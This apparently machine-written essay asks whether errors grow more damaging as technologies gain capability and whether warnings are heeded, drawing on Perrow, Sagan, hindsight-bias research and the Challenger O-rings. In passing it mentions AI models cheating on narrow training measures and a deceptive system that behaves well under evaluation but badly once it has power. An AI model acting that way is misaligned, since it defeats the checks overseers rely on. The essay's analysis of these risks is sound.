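# Do errors grow more damaging as technologies become more capable, and are warnings about them heeded?

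## What the two claims say and how they can be tested

Debates about the safety of powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), often rest on two claims. The damage claim is that a technology's errors do more damage as the technology becomes more capable. The warnings claim is that the people in charge ignore warnings about those errors when money is at stake. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, errors could grow more damaging even in an industry that acts on every warning it gets.

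Both claims now feature in the debate about how fast to develop AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, summarises one of his reasons, which is that AI systems already depart far enough from the goals people set for them (are "misaligned" enough) to cause a catastrophe and only lack the capability. Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, reports his warning about AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code rather than only answering questions. Amodei warned that a more capable group of agents with the same faults as today's could, within six to twelve months, take over large parts of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This closely matches the damage claim, because the faults stay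 the same while the harm grows with capability.

The economist Daron Acemoglu interprets the same events differently in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. In his view, training causes the trouble by rewarding narrow measures, such as the share of tasks a model completes, which encourages models to cheat. If he is right, a company could keep making its models more capable and still reduce the damage by changing how it trains them.

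As for warnings, The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) cites a succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who say that these companies do not take safety seriously enough. Vesti.bg's *Създателите на AI модели ги е страх от творенията им*, a Bulgarian summary of an Axios report, adds that some current staff at OpenAI and Anthropic fear their leaders will put commercial success first. Both companies reject the charge. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) gives the sceptics' case that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and could produce rules that favour the largest firms. It also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. The two camps disagree about whether companies are ignoring true warnings or sensibly discounting exaggerated ones, and counting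 warnings cannot settle that.

### Capability, error and harm

Capability here means a technology's power, speed, reach or range of tasks, not how reliably it works. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, since a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be very reliable at the few things it does. The paper also states a version of the damage claim about agents in passing: "the autonomy that makes them useful also makes their failures costly".

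Four more terms are needed. The error rate is the share of uses (or of hours or units in operation) in which something goes wrong. Severity is the damage that one error does, in deaths, money or some other stated unit. Exposure is how much people use the technology, whether in flights, reactor-years or agent runs. Total harm is what comes out when these are multiplied:

H = n × p × s

where n is exposure, p is the error rate and s is average severity.

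Suppose people use an old machine 1,000 times. It errs in 1 use of 100, and each error does damage of 1, so there are ten errors and H = 10. A more capable machine replaces it and is used 100,000 times. It errs in only 1 use of 10,000, but each error does damage of 50, so there are still ten errors and H = 500. Harm per use has fallen from 0.01 to 0.005, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise the new machine as twice as safe per use, even though it does fifty times as much damage in total.

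In general, total harm rises when exposure multiplied by severity grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. In the example, exposure grew 100-fold and severity 50-fold, a combined increase of 5,000-fold, while the error rate fell only 100-fold. To keep total harm at 10, the new machine's error rate would have had to fall 5,000-fold, to one in 500,000 uses.

"More damaging" can therefore mean at least three things: that the worst event gets worse, that the average event gets worse, or that total harm increases. All three happen together in the example, but one can easily happen without another. The last three rows below change the numbers to show how.

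| Machine | Uses | Errors and their damage | Worst event | Average event | Total harm | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 1,000 | 10 errors of 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| New machine | 100,000 | 10 errors of 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 0.005 |
| One bad accident | 1,000 | 9 errors of 0.1, 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.0059 |
| Wide use | 100,000 | 100 errors of 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.001 |
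| Fewer, costlier errors | 1,000 | 1 error of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.005 |

With the "one bad accident" machine, the worst event is five times as bad as anything the old machine did, but average and total harm are both lower. With the "wide use" machine, total harm is ten times as high, although no single error is worse than before. People who disagree about the damage claim may therefore be using different measures of harm.

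Exposure is the term most often left out. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but such a count reflects n × p, so if use of AI grew by more than 55 per cent over the year, incidents per use fell. Large exposure can also turn a small error rate into a large problem. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds that even modest error rates can make institutions fragile if AI weakens the means by which people notice and correct mistakes. An error that nobody catches goes on doing damage, so weaker correction counts as higher severity in the formula.

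The formula treats one error that does 1,000 units of damage the same as a thousand errors that do 1 unit each. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They defined risk instead as a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage, and a textbook such as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* still gives their version as the more general one. Sorting the list by damage gives a curve showing how likely a loss of at least a given size is. Kaplan and Garrick argued that the whole curve is the risk, and H per unit of exposure is only its average. Rabanser and colleagues face the same problem when they score the safety of AI agents as the probability of breaking a rule times the expected severity. They keep that score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that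 behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would still score well on that average. Average damage is least informative when severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total damage.

A list of scenarios also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of, and this gap matters most for new technologies. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from experience, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That fact is considerable evidence of a low probability if the machine has been in service for decades, but very little if it is a few months old.

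### Warnings, and what it means to heed one

A warning is a statement or signal that a particular danger exists, made before the harm occurs. It can be an engineer's memo or an event. Rai reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described recent break-ins by AI agents as early warning shots.

Kaplan and Garrick count awareness among the safeguards that reduce risk, because a hole in the road around the corner is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. The two claims are therefore connected, since an effective warning makes errors less frequent or less severe. This also makes the damage claim harder to test. If people heed warnings about the most dangerous machines, those machines will have better safety records than we would expect from their capability alone.

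A warning can be heeded to different degrees. At the lowest, someone with authority notices it and perhaps files it. At the next, they act on part of it, for example by ordering a study or adding a label. A warning is fully heeded only if it leads those with authority to change course in time to affect the harm. The distinction matters because an organisation accused of ignoring a warning can nearly always show that it did something.

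Warnings can also be false alarms, meaning that later evidence shows the danger was absent or negligible. This gives four cases.

| | Heeded in time | Not heeded in time |
|---|---|---|
| **True warning** | The harm shrinks or never comes, and the warning may later look like a false alarm | The harm comes, and an inquiry finds the warning in the files |
| **False alarm** | Somebody pays for a precaution that nobody needed | Nothing happens, and few people remember the warning |

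The warnings claim is about true warnings that were ignored (top right). These cases also leave the most records, so studying only disasters makes them look more common than they are. A study of how often people ignore true warnings must also count the ones they heeded (top left). To judge whether it was reasonable to ignore a given warning, it needs the false warnings as well (bottom row), since a manager who receives fifty warnings a year, two of them true, is in a different position from one who receives only two, both true.

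Many warnings can't be sorted this way because they state a probability. TVW quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, who says the median view among surveyed AI researchers is "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if development continues. If everyone survives, that won't show the warning was false.

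Ignoring a warning is not always a mistake, because precautions cost money. Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test for this in American negligence law in 1947. A party is at fault for leaving out a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) times the loss (L). Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe a city that can pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who would prevent a flood costing $1,000,000. The operator is worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. If the city honestly puts the chance at 5 per cent and doesn't hire the operator, its decision is defensible even if the flood it was warned about then happens.

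The warnings claim must therefore be that commercial pressure (from revenue, deadlines, rivals or investors) leads firms to reject precautions that were worth their cost given what was known at the time. Showing that firms weigh costs is not enough, since everyone does so and Hand's test requires it. The claim also has to be tested by comparing firms with armies and state agencies that have nothing to sell. If those organizations ignore true warnings about as often, money is not the main reason warnings are ignored.

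### Judging warnings after the event

Hindsight bias makes it hard to recover what was known at the time. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as a tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as easier to predict than it was. People misremember their own earlier estimates, come to think the event had to happen, or believe they could have foreseen it. In one of their examples, a manager's new employee turns out badly, and the firm looks back over the hiring and finds several "warning signs" that the manager should have noticed. Accident investigators are in much the same position, because they read the files knowing which memo mattered, while the people who received it had many others to read. Baruch Fischhoff, whose experiments founded this line of research, writes in *Hindsight bias* that he was strongly influenced by a study of Pearl Harbor, which described how people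 blamed the American commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

Kamin and Rachlinski measured the effect with their bridge scenario. They gave 76 Stanford students nearly identical evidence about the risk of a flood. Of the 25 who heard it as a planning decision, 24 per cent would have hired the operator. Of the 51 who heard it as a lawsuit after a flood, 57 per cent said the city should have hired the operator. The judge also warned about half of this second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no difference. The experiment shows that the two groups judged differently, but not which group was wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate the risk of events that have not happened yet, which would support those who issue warnings.

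The general size of the bias is less clear. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original 1975 work, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and two less prominent failures since. Professional judges show the bias too. In an experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. All this seems enough reason to distrust anyone's recollection that "everybody knew". It is a much weaker reason to dismiss a dated document that described the fault beforehand, though it still matters how many other faults people were naming that year.

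The kinds of evidence differ in which of these problems they avoid. Theory can explain why damage would rise or why a firm would ignore a memo, but it can't show how often either happens. Long-run accident statistics come closest to measuring n, p and s separately, at least in industries that record their exposure, but they mix the effect of capability with the effects of regulation and experience, and they contain few of the worst events. Accident inquiries show in detail how a fault did its damage and who knew of it, but they are strongly affected by hindsight and leave out accidents that somebody prevented. Case histories that follow a technology over decades can include the years when nothing went wrong, but there are only a handful of them. Collections of past warnings can include false alarms if the collector looked for them. Experiments can isolate a cause such as a deadline, but they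 usually involve students or low stakes. Tests of AI models let researchers vary the model and hold the task fixed, but the damage is mostly simulated. Records of AI incidents cover real damage but almost never include the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate.

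## Theories of why capability could raise or lower the damage of errors

### Machines that outrun their overseers

One argument that capable machines do more damage is based on their speed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, and that a machine that learns can adopt strategies its designer did not foresee. His example is a checkers program at IBM that played better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People may not work out what such a machine was doing until long after it has finished.

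People can correct a machine only if they learn in time that something is wrong. Wiener compares an overseer without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't feel his body's position. Even a machine that people can control in principle can therefore do its damage before anyone steps in. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. The factory runs without malfunctioning, but the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

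Wiener's argument implies that the damage from an error equals the damage done per day multiplied by the number of days until someone stops it. If a factory makes 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day and the owner takes 180 days to notice, he has 1.8 million of them. If the factory were ten times as fast, he would have 18 million. To keep the loss at 1.8 million, he would have to notice within 18 days, which illustrates Wiener's condition that understanding must keep pace with performance.

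This assumes that t does not shrink as r grows, but sometimes it does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and the response included circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. A circuit breaker acts at the machine's speed rather than the overseer's. But it only catches errors that somebody defined beforehand, and it only helps where stopping is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight.

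Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

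Wiener had already called this view a common mistake, and the two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel denies that machines want anything, but the bottle factory can maximize output without wanting to, because its owner gave it that goal. Samuel's argument does count against another of Wiener's suggestions, that increasingly capable machines might dominate their owners as a clever slave might dominate a less intelligent master.

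Samuel (1981) still disagreed with Wiener two decades later. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he called the later fears "largely unjustified", although computers had become far faster and more complex. He also complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. Twenty years without a disaster is some evidence against Wiener. However, Samuel noted that the automatic factory had still not fully arrived and that most computers stored and processed information. Few machines in 1981 were acting on the physical world faster than their owners could check them, so Wiener's theory had hardly been tested.

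### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued that the danger comes from how a system's parts connect. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). It rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a linear system, trouble at one stage affects the next in a familiar order. A system is *tightly coupled* if it has little slack, meaning that its processes can't wait, their order is fixed, and failed parts have few substitutes. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, improvise or do things in another order.

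The two properties vary independently, which gives a grid of four cells. These are some of Perrow's own placements, with the reasons in brief.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: a failure spreads fast, but along a path that engineers can foresee | Nuclear power plant: failures combine in unforeseen ways and spread before operators understand them |
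| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: a fault is visible, and managers can stop the line | University: teaching, research and administration affect one another in odd ways, but there is time to sort it out |

The accident at Three Mile Island is an example from the top right cell. On 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed, and a maintenance tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. Pressure rose, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. During that time a gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back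 the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

None of these faults was remarkable alone. Perrow called the result a *system accident*, or normal accident, and distinguished it from a component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences unfold as expected. He called system accidents normal because he saw them as a property of the system, which better parts and better training won't eliminate. He didn't mean that they are frequent, and he thought most accidents were component failure accidents.

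Perrow doubted that good management could solve the problem, because a nuclear plant needs both decentralised and centralised control, and he argued that no organisation can provide both at once. Complex interactions require decentralised control, so that the people closest to the trouble are free to investigate it, but tight coupling requires centralised control, because there is no time for discussion and everyone must follow the same drill. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

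Perrow treated the damage an accident could do, which he called catastrophic potential, as a separate matter. The failure of a linear system such as a dam can kill thousands, while a complex one such as a university threatens hardly anyone. Perrow weighed this potential against what would be lost by doing without each technology. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting some marine transport and genetic research, and improving chemical plants and aircraft.

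To support the claim that errors grow more damaging as technologies become more capable, the theory needs the extra premise that capability also raises complexity and coupling. More power raises catastrophic potential fairly directly, but its effect on complexity and coupling depends on the design. Engineers often gain performance by removing buffers or by letting one part serve several functions, and both make system accidents more likely. They can also gain it by simplifying, as with the jet engine, which is more powerful than the piston engine it replaced and has far fewer moving parts.

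### The high-reliability reply and Sagan's comparison

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, began studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with surprisingly few accidents: air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, argues that these organisations resolve the conflict over authority that Perrow described by switching between ways of working. In routine periods orders come down the ranks. When the pace picks up, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and in emergencies everyone follows a rehearsed plan. On a carrier even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the deck can stop a landing.

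The psychologist Karl Weick argued that an organisation can let its members decide for themselves if it trains them in the same assumptions, because their decisions will then be compatible. He also stressed that safe operation takes constant small adjustments that leave no trace, so an uneventful year may result from a great deal of work.

The Berkeley group studied only organisations with good records, so it could not show that organisations with bad records followed the same practices less. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control also had generous budgets and many chances to practise, which developers of a new technology in a competitive market may lack.

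In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories by comparing what each predicted about the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory because there had been no accidental nuclear detonation or accidental war, and the military had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful.

Sagan found many close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. Bombers flew there as a backup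 check on the base's warning radar, in case the radar or its communications failed. But the flights also created the risk of a worse error. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base or a bomb had gone off, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better, and that the commands learned less from their mishaps than the optimists expected, partly because secrecy and the wish to avoid blame kept the details from people who could have used them. La Porte objected in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, since the Berkeley group had never claimed that organisations could prevent every accident. Near misses don't settle the matter. The Wisconsin episode shows that an absurd interaction can get nuclear-armed aircraft rolling and that an alert officer can stop them. To tell luck from good organisation, we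 would need to know how often such sequences begin and what share of them people stop.

The objection that Perrow's theory is hard to refute applies here too. He gave no accident rate, so a plant with no system accident may just not have had one yet. He placed systems on the grid by judgement, so people may be inclined to call a system complex after it fails in a surprising way. A fairer test scores complexity before any failure. Frederick Wolf did something like this with American oil refineries in 2001 and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases. That supports the theory, although a count of releases doesn't show that unforeseen interactions caused them.

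The sociologist Andrew Hopkins raised a different objection in 2001, arguing that Three Mile Island was foreseeable and therefore not a normal accident. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer had asked for clearer instructions to operators, but these had not gone out by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

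Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, take a position between the two. They agree with Perrow that an accident can happen even when every component works to specification, and conclude that testing an AI model alone cannot establish the safety of the system around it. But they reject the view that disasters come from freak interactions, because in the best-known cases people had recognised the hazards and organisations had not acted. This matters for whether warnings are heeded, because people can only warn about hazards they have recognised. Hindsight bias may, however, make the hazards look better recognised than they were.

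### Reasons damage could fall

People learn from accidents what to fix. In 1964 the engineer James Duane reported that as developers found and fixed faults in several kinds of machinery, the average failure rate fell as a power of total operating hours. If the rate falls with the square root of operating hours, a hundredfold increase in hours cuts the rate tenfold, but the total number of failures still rises tenfold. This kind of learning also requires failures that are frequent enough to study and mild enough to survive, so it suits a technology with many small accidents better than one with a few enormous ones. A new design may also undo some of the improvement.

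Redundancy can cut the error rate much faster. If a safety device fails 1 time in 100 when needed, two independent ones fail together only 1 time in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each device's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a shared software bug. The two devices then fail together about 1 time in 900, and a third would hardly help. Sagan later added that people may take less care when they believe someone else is also checking, and that managers may use the extra margin to run the system faster.

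Regulators can force an industry to add such protection or keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on both regulation and the caution of operators. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI's risks arise mainly when people use it, and that organisations adopt it slowly where errors have serious consequences, because complex models are hard to test for every condition they will meet. A system would therefore have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. In their example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers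 could expand testing on real roads. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan also uses the consequences of errors to explain why AI research tools have been more useful than agents that shop on the web.

Suppose an operator permits a task only when the error rate times the severity is at most 0.01. An error that does damage of 1 can then occur in at most 1 in 100 uses, and an error that does damage of 1,000 in at most 1 in 100,000. Under this rule, expected harm per use stays at or below 0.01 however capable the machine is. The worst error can still be a thousand times as bad, and total harm can still rise with use, so the argument, if it succeeds, rebuts only the claim that expected harm per use grows with capability.

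Proving reliability also gets harder as the stakes rise. A run of N uses without an error shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below roughly 3/N. The minor task needs about 300 error-free trials and the major one about 300,000. Success on minor tasks can replace missing trials on major ones only if the system errs as rarely on both. That would not hold for a deceptive system, which behaves well under evaluation and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve its detection as well. Those who fear that a very capable system could defeat any such check disagree, and this is probably the main source of the dispute between the two sides.

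The evidence for slow adoption is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of algorithms that predict people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as judging criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. They also cite a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was relying partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. The failure is a good reason for caution, but it also shows that hospitals used the tool on patients before anyone had established that it worked there.

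They acknowledge that the pressure for safety is weaker where harm is hard to trace to a product, as with social media. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. They rely instead on strengthening defences against misuse.

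### Risk compensation

People may respond to a safer machine by taking more risks with it. The economist Sam Peltzman applied this idea to cars in 1975. American regulators had required seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection since the mid-1960s. Peltzman reasoned that drivers would drive faster if a crash was less likely to kill them. He projected what death rates would have been without the rules and found that the rules had not reduced total deaths. Fewer occupants died per accident, but more accidents and more pedestrian deaths offset this.

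A complete offset requires a large change in behaviour. If a device makes each crash 20 per cent less deadly, drivers must have 25 per cent more crashes to cancel the benefit, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Later tests mostly found less than a complete offset. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that adopted seat-belt laws at different times. They reported in 2003 that the laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant sign of more dangerous driving. An experiment with Munich taxis fits Peltzman's theory better. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and their drivers drove less carefully.

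Drivers may compensate more for better brakes than for seat belts because they notice better brakes on every journey and can use them to drive faster, while a seat belt makes no difference until a crash. If so, people are most likely to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk when it also makes the technology more capable. A company could do the same by giving a more reliable AI agent wider permissions or checking its work less often.

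### What each theory predicts

The theories differ in what they lead one to expect from accident records and experiments.

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's argument about speed | Damage per error rises as machines speed up, unless detection speeds up as well | Faster machines do no more damage per error, although people take as long as before to notice |
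| Samuel's refutation | Harm traces back to a malfunction or to what people instructed the machine to do | Machines cause harm in pursuit of goals that their instructions cannot explain |
| Normal accident theory | Complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents from unforeseen interactions than other systems with the same exposure, even under good management | Well-run systems of this kind have no more such accidents than simple ones |
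| High-reliability theory | Among equally complex systems, those with the practices La Porte and Weick described have fewer accidents, and stop more dangerous sequences early | The practices make no difference once budgets and experience are equal |
| Learning and redundancy | Error rates fall with accumulated use and with each independent backup | Rates stay level, or the same faults recur and backups fail together |
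| Withholding of consequential tasks | AI reaches high-stakes work late and after evidence of reliability, so severe accidents are rare | Operators hand over such work early, or severe damage comes from systems still in development |
| Risk compensation | After a safety improvement people take more risks, and some harm shifts to bystanders | Behaviour stays the same, and harm falls by as much as engineers calculated |

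## Theories of why organisations do not act on warnings

An engineer asked for clearer instructions to operators before the Three Mile Island accident but did not get them in time. One of the two main explanations for failures like this is that managers understand the danger but decide that avoiding it costs too much. The other is that they have come to see the danger as normal.

Hand's test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss, helps to distinguish managers who weigh safety against profit from those who have got used to a danger. The first group may reject a precaution that passes the test because their company would pay only part of the loss, or because a delay costs the company more than it costs anyone else. The second group rejects it because they underestimate the probability of the loss. Heavier penalties should influence managers who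 calculate, but will have little effect on those who sincerely believe the machine is safe.

### Calculation, incubation and drift

In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz wrote about a kind of firm they called the "amoral calculator", which obeys a safety rule only if the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose such a firm can save $1 million by skipping an inspection, and the fine is $5 million. If inspectors catch 10 per cent of offenders, the expected fine is $500,000 and the firm skips the inspection. At 30 per cent, the expected fine is $1.5 million and it complies. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, connects this model to rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by the costs and benefits that individuals weigh.

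Drawing on dozens of official inquiries, the British sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that a disaster usually follows an *incubation period*, in which events that contradict the accepted beliefs about a hazard pile up unnoticed or misunderstood. At Aberfan in Wales, a tip of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Tips in the area had slid before, and a council engineer had written about the danger to the school three years earlier. Turner also described *decoys*, well-defined problems that absorb people's attention while a vaguer and more serious one develops.

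*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published 1996) describes how NASA's engineers and managers found an anomaly, studied it, judged it acceptable and then used it as the baseline for judging the next one. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. The people involved don't feel they are lowering a standard, because each decision departs only slightly from the one before.

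Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) puts more weight on scarcity and competition, which push an organisation towards the edge of safe operation in small steps. One of his examples is a screw that moves part of an airliner's tail, which the manufacturer recommended in the 1960s greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours. Alaska Airlines extended the interval several times, and by 1996 it was about 2,550 hours. In 2000 the screw's threads failed on one of its planes and 88 people died. On this theory, financial pressure can lead an organisation to neglect a danger without anyone ever choosing money over safety.

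### The O-rings

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the best-documented test of these explanations. Morton Thiokol built the two solid-fuel boosters that helped lift the shuttle. It made them in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, with two rubber O-rings, a main ring and a backup, to seal each joint. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that it had.

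| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure the joint opened, although the design had it closing | Thiokol saw no serious problem, and two memos of protest from Marshall engineers drew no known reply |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a main ring | They left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
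| February 1984 | Two joints showed erosion after one flight | They accepted that more erosion was possible and kept flying |
| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, soot had passed the main ring and heat had reached the backup | Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A main ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint" and waived it for each of the next six flights |

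Managers had technical reasons for carrying on. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5 per cent. The ring at the nozzle then lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, blamed the leak check, which he thought was too weak to reveal that the ring had never been able to seal.

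NASA therefore used a higher pressure for the leak check, but the check also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the pressure at the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. The leak check may have been a decoy in Turner's sense, because it gave engineers a clear problem to work on while they paid less attention to cold.

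The warnings became blunter in 1985. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice president that a similar failure in a joint between segments would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, but in October its manager for the ignition system, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who had written the internal request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Most of these warnings were partly heeded. They led to tests, briefings or a formal constraint, but flights continued.

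### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F, and cold makes rubber O-rings stiff and slow to fill a gap. Thiokol had bench-tested this in 1985. At 100°F an O-ring kept contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The booster's backup ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

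On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest ring temperature at any earlier launch. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy objected that this would create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. Someone also pointed out that soot had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

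Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided that Thiokol would recommend launch. The NASA officials with the final say never heard of the engineers' objections. The next morning, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

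Lund attributed his change of mind to a reversal of the burden of proof. Thiokol was used to proving that it was ready to fly, but that night, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". If the evidence suggests a 20 per cent chance that the seal will fail, managers who must be 99 per cent sure of success to launch will delay, while managers who must be 99 per cent sure of failure to delay will launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the joints would fail, because five of them held.

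The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. Their charts compared only flights with damage, which showed no clear effect of temperature. Across all flights, the joints between segments were damaged on all 4 launches at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The statistician Edward Tufte, cited in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, has also stressed the importance of showing all the flights. The comparison is easier to make in hindsight, knowing to plot temperature and where to divide the flights, but all the data existed that evening.

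### Mistake, misconduct or power

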